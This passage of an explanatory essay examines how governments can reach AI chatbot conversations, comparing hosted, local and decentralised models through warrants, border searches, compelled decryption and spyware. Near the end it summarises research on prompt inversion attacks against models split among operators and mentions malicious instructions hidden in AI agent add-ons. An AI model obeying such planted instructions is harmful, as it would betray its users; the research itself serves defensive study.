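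The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 gives journalists some extra protection by restricting searches for material that someone is preparing for publication. Congress passed it after the Supreme Court allowed the search of a student newspaper in *Zurcher*. The restriction doesn't apply when officers have probable cause to believe that the journalist committed the crime that the material relates to. Merely possessing the material usually doesn't count as that crime, but it can if the material is classified, so the Act may not protect a reporter who has classified documents.

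Officers don't need a warrant if she agrees to a search, as the Missouri student did when police asked for his phone. Someone who shares the computer may be able to agree on her behalf. If the newsroom owns the laptop, it may be able to hand the machine over without her consent.

### Searches at the border

Someone crossing the US border has much less protection. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's current directive, *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), lets an officer look through a phone or laptop by hand without suspecting anything. An "advanced" search, in which the officer connects equipment to copy or analyse the contents, requires a supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion of a violation or a national-security concern. Using equipment only to get past a password doesn't make a search advanced.

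Officers may examine only what is on the device. They must disconnect it from the network, or have the traveller do so, and may not deliberately open data stored only on a remote server. A local model can therefore be the worse choice at the border. Officers could inspect the reporter's LM Studio history and any ChatGPT history the app had saved on her laptop, but not ChatGPT history that existed only on OpenAI's servers.

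If she refused to give her passcode, the agency could keep the laptop, normally for up to five days, though managers can extend that. It must normally destroy its copies within 21 days of finishing the search unless it has a legal ground for keeping them. The directive's only protection for journalists' work is that the agency must handle it in line with applicable law and agency policy, and the directive gives travellers no enforceable rights.

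These searches are rare. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project reports 55,318 device searches in the 2025 fiscal year, almost a quarter of them of US citizens. The law firm Steptoe reports more than 419 million travellers that year, or about one search for every 7,600 travellers. As with demands to OpenAI, the average is a poor estimate of the reporter's own risk.

Most federal appeals courts have accepted border searches of phones without a warrant. In September 2026 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, went further in *United States v. Alisigwe*, holding that officers need no suspicion either. Officials at JFK airport had asked a man suspected of fraud to unlock his phone, skimmed through it and found evidence. In Reason's *Second Circuit Rejects Limits on Border Searches of Cell Phones* (2026), Orin Kerr argues that the court should have followed *Riley*. He writes that border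 searches exist to keep out smuggled goods and people and to collect tariffs, and that a person cannot be hidden in a phone. He thinks officers search phones for ordinary evidence of crime and should get a warrant to do so, at least if the owner is a citizen.

Kerr's argument is strong for a local chat because the chat has nothing to do with tariffs. The government's best reply is that some data is itself contraband, including abuse images and, according to the directive, illegally transferred classified information. That reply could cover the leaked document, but not the reporter's questions about it.

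The Immigration Policy Tracking Project counts the Fourth and Ninth Circuits as requiring warrants for border searches in at least some circumstances. But the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Belmonte Cardozo* (FindLaw) starts from the rule that border searches can be reasonable without a warrant, so the courts may disagree less than it appears from this count. *Anibowei v. Blanche Petition for Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to settle the question. George Anibowei is an immigration lawyer and US citizen whose phone officers have searched at least five times. The government waived its right to respond in September, according to the Court's docket.

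### Forcing someone to unlock a device

Even with a valid warrant, officers may be unable to read the laptop if it is encrypted. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling people to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case. Courts ask whether an act is compelled, incriminating and "testimonial", meaning roughly that it reveals something in the person's mind.

Telling the police a password fits that description well. But some courts make an exception if the government already knows everything the act would reveal, such as that the phone belongs to the suspect and that he knows the code. The highest courts of Massachusetts, New Jersey and Illinois have allowed the government to compel passcodes on this basis, while those of Pennsylvania and Indiana have ruled for the defendant.

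Federal appeals courts are divided over whether forcing someone to unlock a phone with a thumbprint violates the Fifth Amendment. In *United States v. Payne*, officers used a man's thumb to unlock his phone. The Ninth Circuit found that this took no mental effort and resembled fingerprinting or a blood test at a police station, according to the Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?*. In *United States v. Brown*, an FBI agent ordered a January 6 defendant to unlock his phone with his thumbprint, and the D.C. Circuit found a violation. The legal-commentary site CAFE quotes the court's reasoning that unlocking the phone conveyed the thought "I have control over and access to this phone".

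The two decisions are easier to reconcile than their results suggest. Officers used Payne's thumb as an object, whereas Brown had to respond to an order and so showed which finger unlocked the phone. If other courts accept that distinction, the reporter's protection could depend on whether an officer took hold of her hand or told her to use it. *Opening Pandora's Phone*, a Texas Law Review essay, points out that for now her protection also depends on where she is.

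The defence lawyers' association NACDL argues more broadly that unlocking a device is an act of translation, and therefore of communication, because decryption turns unreadable data into readable text. But the device does the translating, while its owner only supplies the key. A court could regard supplying the key as no more communicative than opening a safe.

The Fifth Amendment may not help the reporter if prosecutors want only to identify her source. They could grant her immunity, which would stop them from using what they found on her laptop against her, and then ask a judge to order her to unlock it. If she refused, the judge could jail her for contempt.

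British law is more direct. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, the authorities can serve a notice requiring someone to decrypt data or, in some circumstances, to hand over the key. They generally need a judge's permission first. Anyone who knowingly disobeys a notice can be imprisoned for up to two years, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. A British user of a local model can therefore be prosecuted for refusing to decrypt a chat, even if nothing in it is incriminating.

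Destroying the data is riskier still. US prosecutors have charged Samuel Tunick of Atlanta under a law against destroying property to prevent its seizure, alleging that he gave border officers a passcode that wiped his phone. SC Media's *Man charged for using phone's 'duress' password to wipe data* (2026) reports that the case is believed to be the first of its kind in the United States. Tunick is contesting the charge, and his lawyers argue that the seizure was unlawful. Routinely deleting old chats is normally lawful, but deleting them to defeat a known investigation can be a crime, whether the model is local or hosted.

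### Breaking in

Governments can also get into a device without its owner's help. Police buy tools that exploit flaws in phones to unlock them or copy their contents, and a third party helped the FBI unlock the San Bernardino phone in 2016. How well these tools work depends on the phone's model and software, the strength of the passcode, and whether anyone has unlocked the phone since it was last switched on.

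Spyware lets an agency search a device while its owner still has it. Since 2016, US federal rules have let a judge authorise the remote search of a computer whose user has hidden its location by technical means, even if it turns out to be in another district. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act allows such searches under "equipment interference" warrants. German courts can approve secret online searches in investigations of especially serious crimes. The Berlin prosecutors might therefore be able to use one against the energy adviser if they could show that the bribery was serious enough.

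Spyware removes most of the privacy a local model provides. It can read a prompt as the user types it, before any encryption, and can open files while the disk is unlocked. It would capture a ChatGPT conversation just as easily. But an agency has to find a usable flaw and attack each target's device, at the risk that the manufacturer notices the flaw and fixes it. The effort and risk protect the many people no agency would bother to target this way, but give much less protection to a reporter with a classified document.

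### How a local conversation leaves the machine

A local model can draw only on its training data and what the user gives it. If the reporter asks about an abbreviation that wasn't in its training data, the program may offer to search the web. The model then writes a query, perhaps containing the abbreviation and the agency's name, and a search company receives it along with her IP address. Police could find that query with a keyword warrant, the method they used in the Colorado arson case.

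Other tools may send more, such as a program that uploads the whole file to an online translation service or document converter. The company that runs the service then holds a copy under its own retention rules, and the reporter may not know which company that is.

The largest leak occurs when the user switches to a hosted model. Several of the programs Jeong and colleagues examined can use both local and hosted models. The user enters an API key, a code that links the program to an account with a company such as OpenAI, and can then choose a hosted model from the same menu. These programs keep the conversation on the computer and resend it with each request. If the reporter began with a local model and switched to OpenAI's for one hard question, the program could send OpenAI the whole earlier conversation, including text from the leaked document.

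OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default, so Jeong and colleagues understate what an investigator could obtain when they say that the hosted service typically doesn't keep this history. An examiner who finds the API key also knows which company to approach and can identify the account. Most of the programs store the key on the disk, and Jan wrote it into its log in plain text.

A user can avoid these leaks by turning off web access and outside tools and not adding a hosted model. She is then limited to what the local model can do alone.

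### What local models cost in money and quality

The main constraint is memory. A model's weights must fit in the computer's memory for the model to run at a useful speed, and their size is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one. Developers shrink models by quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely and somewhat reduces quality. At four bits, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes. Murtuza notes that llama.cpp can run quantised models on machines with as little as 6 gigabytes of memory.

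Speed depends largely on how fast the machine can read those weights, because it has to read them for every token (about three-quarters of a word) it writes. Dividing the memory's speed by the amount of data read per token gives an upper limit on tokens per second. The prices below are from the hardware's launch in 2025, and buyers have often paid more since.

| Machine | Model it can run at four bits | Size of weights | Upper limit on speed | Price |
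|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory | 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | About 25 tokens a second | Nothing extra |
| Desktop with an NVIDIA RTX 5090 graphics card | 32 billion parameters | 16 GB | About 110 tokens a second | $1,999 for the card alone |
| Apple Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | About 336 GB | About 43 tokens a second | About $9,500 |

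DeepSeek-R1 runs faster than its size suggests because it uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Real speeds are lower than these limits, and a laptop may also need minutes to read a long document before it starts to answer. Even so, 15 tokens a second is faster than most people read. The graphics card costs more than eight years of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription.

The quality gap depends on which open-weight model the user can run. In late 2026 the best ones are months rather than years behind the leading hosted models, but they are too large for any ordinary computer. Models that fit on a laptop are further behind. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, is an open-weight model that needs 16 gigabytes of memory. On common tests, it roughly matched a small hosted model that OpenAI had released six months earlier. Hosted models have since improved a great deal,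 particularly at long tasks that involve using other software.

Much of that gap may not matter to the reporter. A laptop model can summarise a document and pick out claims to check, because the information it needs is in the document. It is less reliable at explaining obscure abbreviations or guessing which office wrote the document, since a small model has learned fewer facts and may confidently make something up. She could check its answers against a printed directory or with a colleague, but using a search engine would create the outside record that she ran the model locally to avoid.

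## Whether decentralised AI protects conversations from governments

Supporters of decentralised AI think people would be safer with no central archive of conversations than with one guarded by companies and courts. The term covers two very different arrangements, in which the model runs either on the user's own machine or on a network of strangers' machines.

### The argument and its premises

Erik Voorhees, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, launched the chatbot service Venice in 2024 with an essay that compared separating AI from the state to separating church from state (Axios, 2024). A year later, in an interview with Chris (2025), he argued that central powers have always tried to capture society's basic systems, and called for a "separation of mind and state" (*Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds*).

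In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, first lists the danger that a remote model receives his private data and its owner later uses or sells it. A government could demand or buy that data too.

As an argument about governments, the case has five premises:

1. Companies that run hosted models keep conversations and can link them to users.
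2. Governments will seek whatever companies keep.
3. The laws and promises that now limit access can change.
4. A government can't get from a company what the company doesn't have.
5. Decentralised AI leaves no company holding the conversation.

Voorhees overstates the first premise. His launch announcement, which hunted.space reproduces, describes every prompt to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as "stored forever, attached to your identity, and shared with governments". The large services normally remove chats that users delete, and governments obtain a tiny share of all chats. But an ordinary ChatGPT conversation stays in the account until the user deletes it, so a milder version of the premise is true.

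The second premise is well supported. EFF calls it "an old story" that police and private litigants eventually seek access to any large store of user data, and government requests to OpenAI for such data have risen steeply since 2024.

The third is true, but the law can also change in users' favour, as it did in *Chatrie*. Decentralisation also does not exempt anyone from the law. Britain can already imprison people who refuse to decrypt their own files, and a legislature could require the operators of a network to keep logs.

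The fourth premise holds for old conversations, as it did for the location records that Google moved to users' phones. It is less reliable for future conversations, because a court may order a company that handles readable text to start copying it. Somebody other than the company may also have the text, so the fifth premise matters most. The fifth premise is true of a local model with no outside connections, but often false of the other services that people call decentralised.

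### Proxies that hide the user's name

Venice is mainly an anonymising proxy between its customers and the companies that run the models. Venice's *Privacy* describes four modes:

- In the anonymous mode, the model's provider can read the prompt but doesn't learn the customer's Venice identity.
- In the private mode, the prompt goes to providers that have agreed by contract not to keep it.
- In the third mode, the model runs in protected hardware, but the customer can still send Venice readable text.
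- In the end-to-end encrypted mode, the customer's device encrypts the prompt first, and Venice relays text that it can't read.

Voorhees said in the interview that Venice "doesn't know your conversation content". For the first three modes, it would be more accurate to say that Venice doesn't keep the content. NEAR AI, which supplies Venice with protected hardware, says that in Venice's standard design the computer running the model has access to the text of the current conversation, but not to the user's identity or history.

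Venice may also process account or wallet identifiers, IP addresses, the time of each request, the model chosen and the number of tokens. Suppose the reporter used the anonymous mode and the model's provider kept her prompt for 30 days. A search of the provider's stored prompts for a sentence from the leaked document would lead investigators to Venice. They could then ask Venice which customer had sent a prompt of that length to that model at that time. If Venice still had the record, investigators would need two demands to find her instead of one.

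Buterin points out that a server may also recognise successive requests as coming from one person. He proposes a payment system built on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a user prove that she has paid without revealing who she is or which earlier requests were hers. Mixnets, which shuffle many people's traffic together, would hide her IP address. Neither technique hides the words of a request, so he would also have a local model remove private details before sending anything. The model might remove the reporter's mention of a meeting in March, but she could hardly ask about the leaked document without including some of it.

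Venice's encrypted mode gives her more protection, but Bednar (2026) found gaps when he audited it in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*. A gateway run by another company, Phala, decrypts the prompt inside protected hardware and forwards it to the machine with the model. Bednar couldn't tell from the attestation whether anyone had given themselves an administrator's login to the gateway, and error logs could expose fragments of failed requests. He still considered the attestation much better evidence than a promise not to log.

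### How a prompt crosses an operator network

An operator network spreads the work across computers, called nodes, whose owners usually earn cryptocurrency for running models. COCOON is one such network, built on the TON blockchain, a shared public ledger. Suppose a messaging app offers the reporter a chatbot that uses it:

1. Her phone sends the prompt to the app's own server, where COCOON's client software runs.
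2. The client contacts a COCOON proxy, a computer that assigns work, and checks its attestation against a list of approved software on the blockchain.
3. The proxy chooses a worker, a computer with a graphics processor, according to its model, workload and reputation. It checks the worker's attestation too.
4. The client sends the prompt with a payment, and the worker runs the model inside protected hardware.
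5. The answer comes back through the proxy, which pays the worker.

If the hardware works as intended, the owners of the proxy and the worker can't read the prompt. But the company behind the app can, because its server handles the text before COCOON encrypts it. The agency could serve that company with a warrant just as it could serve OpenAI. COCOON is developing a version of the client for phones and desktop computers, which would encrypt prompts before the company could read them.

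COCOON is also only partly decentralised. Its team runs the proxies and controls the list of approved software, though it plans to open up both. Until then, a government that wanted altered software on the network could approach that team.

Other networks give readable text to strangers. According to Gonka's *Architecture*, a customer sends each request to a randomly chosen host, which passes it to a second random host that runs the model. The first host also records the "inference input" on a public blockchain. The description doesn't specify whether this means the customer's words or only a fingerprint of them. If it means the words, an agency could search them without serving a legal demand on anyone.

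According to Crynux Network's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the network's official software deletes a prompt after the task, but the network "cannot technically prevent" operators from running other software that keeps it. On Tangle, each operator declares its own data policy, and the blockchain records the model, operator, time and token count of every request, according to Tangle's *Privacy Policy* (2026). Those public records omit the text, but an investigator could use them to identify the operator that received it.

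### Operators under orders, and governments as operators

A government can compel an operator only if it can find one within its jurisdiction. Someone in Ohio who sells processing to the public looks like a remote computing service under the Stored Communications Act, so investigators could probably use the same subpoenas and warrants they would use for OpenAI. He is much less likely than OpenAI to have a lawyer or a policy of insisting on a warrant. Section 702 probably covers a node in an American data centre, though the exception for homes might protect one in a spare room. An anonymous operator is harder to compel, but also harder for users to hold to any promise.

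An agency could also become an operator. Chutes, another network, describes its operators as "anonymous and permissionless", and Nesa's *Why Privacy Matters in Decentralized AI* warns that anyone can start a node and receive users' inputs. Suppose an intelligence agency ran 5% of the nodes in a network that assigned requests at random. It would have about a 64% chance of receiving at least one of a user's 20 requests (1 − 0.95²⁰). If two operators handled each request, as on Gonka, the chance would be about 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Many chat programs resend the earlier conversation with each new question, so one request might reveal everything said up to that point.

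The agency couldn't choose whose prompts it received, and they might arrive without names. But it could search them for a phrase. This would amount to a reverse search, with no company able to object. In an American court, the government would probably compare its node to an undercover officer, who generally doesn't need a warrant to listen to what people choose to tell him. The user could cite *Chatrie* and argue that she hadn't "truly shared" her words. Her argument would be weaker than a ChatGPT user's if the network had warned her that strangers might keep her prompts.

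Protected hardware reduces this danger. In *End-to-End Encrypted AI Inference with Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Agar writes that in Chutes' encrypted mode, the user's computer encrypts the prompt for one particular protected machine, and that Chutes itself sees only routing and usage data. Agar also writes that even someone with physical access to the server's memory can't extract the keys, which is hard to reconcile with the TEE.fail attack on Intel systems. A node's operator owns the machine and can tamper with it undisturbed, whereas Apple and Meta can at least control who enters their buildings. Chutes concedes that protected hardware has flaws, and adds repeated software checks and limits on outgoing connections.

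### Splitting the model among operators

Some networks divide the model so that no operator runs all of it. A large model processes text in dozens of successive layers. In Petals, a system from Hugging Face and Yandex's research arm, each participant runs a few layers and passes the result to the next as lists of numbers called activations. Later participants never receive the words, but this does not necessarily hide the prompt from them.

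*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed that when a model is split among several participants, one of them can recover much of a user's prompt. In the experiments, the user ran the model's first layers, and another participant did its share of the work correctly while recording the activations (intermediate numbers) it received. Because the model's weights were public, this participant could search for the text that would have produced those activations. With a 65-billion-parameter model split among four participants, the last one recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of Skytrax reviews, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. In a test of one defence, which added random noise to the activations, the attack still recovered 79.5%.

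*Hidden No More*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, reports recovering prompts almost perfectly from several open-weight models. It proposes dividing the words of the prompt among the operators instead. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a related finding that anyone with a model's cache (its working record of the conversation so far) can recover the prompt from a single layer of that cache. A leaked document full of rare abbreviations may be harder to reconstruct than a review, but an investigator who already has the original needs only enough text to recognise it.

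### Six ways to ask the same question

The table compares six ways the reporter could have asked about the leaked document. The column on intelligence directives assumes that the energy adviser asked instead, because the reporter is American and the government can't use Section 702 to target Americans. The entries for the operator network assume a network without protected hardware. These entries are inferences from the networks' designs, because no published examples of such demands were available.

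| Arrangement | Subpoena | Warrant | Reverse warrant | Intelligence directive | Voluntary report | Device seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Account details | Saved chats, files and account records | Her account, if the chat still exists | Saved chats and new ones | Any chat the company decides to report | Her whole history, if the app is signed in |
| Business account with zero data retention | The newsroom's account details | Normally no text from the AI company; any copy the newsroom kept | Normally nothing | Possibly new prompts as they arrive | Flagged abuse images; little else | Whatever her work software saved |
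| Confidential-computing service | Account details, if any | Account records and any encrypted history | Nothing readable, except perhaps web searches | Nothing readable, unless the protection fails | Normally nothing | Chats or keys on the device |
| Rented server | Billing records; possibly content, with notice to her | A copy of the server's disk | Little, unless the host can search customers' disks | A copy of the disk, and possibly live data | Unlikely, because the host has little reason to look | The server's login and any local copies |
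| Operator network | Any gateway or payment records | Any copy that a known operator kept | No central archive, but perhaps a public ledger | Data from US operators; an agency could also run nodes | Whatever an operator chooses to pass on | Chats and payment wallet on the device |
| Local machine | Possibly a record of the download | No AI company to serve; officers must search the machine | Nothing | No AI company to direct; the agency must break in | Nothing | Everything saved, if officers can unlock it |

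A local model protects most against reverse warrants and voluntary reports, because both need someone who can search or watch many people's conversations. It protects least against device seizure. An operator network also removes the central archive, but it replaces one company with a published policy with many operators who may have none.

### How much people would gain

Decentralised AI would give most people little protection in practice, because governments ask for very few users' chats. Advocates can reply that a single order may affect everyone, as when a judge stopped OpenAI from deleting most consumer chats. EFF also warns that people will avoid asking about abortion pills or an abusive partner if they think the police may read the question. Both points are fair, but neither makes it likely that a government will ask for an average user's chats.

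*Chatrie* has also made hosted chats safer than they were when Voorhees launched Venice. But before the ruling, Pfefferkorn predicted that whoever disliked it would "split hairs", noting that many lower courts had read *Carpenter* narrowly. The decision doesn't bind foreign governments, and an agency with probable cause could comply with it fully and still read the reporter's conversation.

With a local model, a single search of her laptop might expose the chat, the leaked file and her notes on other sources. Advocates of local models answer that officers first have to suspect her and seize the laptop, and that they can seize a ChatGPT user's laptop too. This is a good answer if she keeps the disk encrypted and the software up to date.

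Many people don't secure the models they run locally. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* cites surveys that found local models reachable from the public internet. Buterin calls much of the local AI world "cavalier" about security, and quotes researchers who found malicious instructions in roughly 15% of the add-ons they had seen for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. Local agents also depend on outside services for searches and payments, and Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that each interaction with these services leaves a log.

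Buterin's remedy is to confine the model to one folder, require a person's approval before it messages anyone else, and search a terabyte of downloaded reference material before going online. These precautions are sensible, but even Buterin, an experienced programmer, warns readers not to assume that his set-up is secure.

Cost and quality also lead people back to hosted models. Buterin's local model wrote simple games well but failed at a hard cryptography task, so he sent the problem to Claude, which solved it on the first attempt. Bednar calculates that a $10,000 pair of small AI computers, replaced after two years, costs $460 to $480 a month including electricity. This is cheaper than paying for a model like DeepSeek's through an API only if the owner processes more than half a billion tokens a month.

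For those who can't afford a powerful laptop, Buterin suggests buying a machine with friends and connecting to it remotely. But that machine could then hold everyone's conversations, and officers with a warrant for the home where it is kept might collect them all.

### What safety monitoring would lose

AI companies cannot notice a dangerous conversation on a local machine. If Darren Zhou, whom OpenAI reported to the FBI, had used a local model, police would have had only his anonymous text messages to investigate. A local model also sends no reports of suspected child abuse material, though other companies might still detect some images if the user shared them online.

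Voorhees rejects this objection. He told Chris that talking to a machine "cannot be unethical, because there is no victim", and that possible later misuse is no better reason to restrict a chatbot than to restrict a pencil. He is right that most people who write about violence harm nobody. But a chatbot, unlike a pencil, can answer follow-up questions about how to carry out an attack, and if a program makes a sexual image of a real child, that child is a victim even if nobody else sees it.

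Advocates' stronger reply is that the evidence for monitoring is weak. AI companies don't publish error rates for their referrals to the police, and OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker without reporting her. Anyone determined to avoid monitoring can also download an open-weight model today. Still, many offenders don't try to avoid it, including Zhou and the suspect in the Maine case.

Switching to locally run models would reduce the warnings police receive more than the evidence available to courts. Many of the chat logs that the Washington Post found in court cases came from people's devices, and a local program might well have saved them too.

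This trade-off also arises in centralised services. Meta, for example, can't see the results of safety checks in its sealed service. Under Buterin's payment proposal, users would put down a deposit and lose it if they broke the rules, with another AI model perhaps acting as judge. That might deter some misuse without identifying anyone, but it wouldn't warn the target of a user's threats.

### Stronger law and less retention

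Changes to the law and to company practices would also protect people who will never install a model. EFF wants AI companies to hold less data that the police can reach, fight bulk orders in court, give users advance notice of demands, and publish how many demands they receive, counting bulk orders separately. Congress could require a warrant for all content, restrict reverse searches and stop agencies from buying data. Under these changes, companies could still scan incoming prompts and report emergencies.

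Pfefferkorn quotes Jackie O'Neil, who observes that police who want a reverse search are "at the mercy of" companies unless the law makes those companies retain or organise data. Pfefferkorn thinks customers can influence how companies use that power, and points to a surge in downloads of Claude after Anthropic stood up to the Defense Department over issues including mass surveillance of Americans.

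But a company can reverse its own choice, as Anthropic did when it restricted zero data retention for its strongest models, and a court can override that choice. An American statute can't stop a foreign agency from hacking a server, and a warrant requirement wouldn't protect the reporter from an agency that could get a warrant.

The two remedies work well together, because an organisation can reserve local tools for the few conversations that need them. The technology head of a non-profit newsroom describes such a policy in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*. The newsroom bans the use of hosted models with reporting notes and information about sources, has switched off the AI assistants in its cloud services, and encrypts sensitive documents on its own devices before storing them. Under this policy, the reporter could have kept using ChatGPT for routine work, but she couldn't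 have uploaded the leaked document to it.
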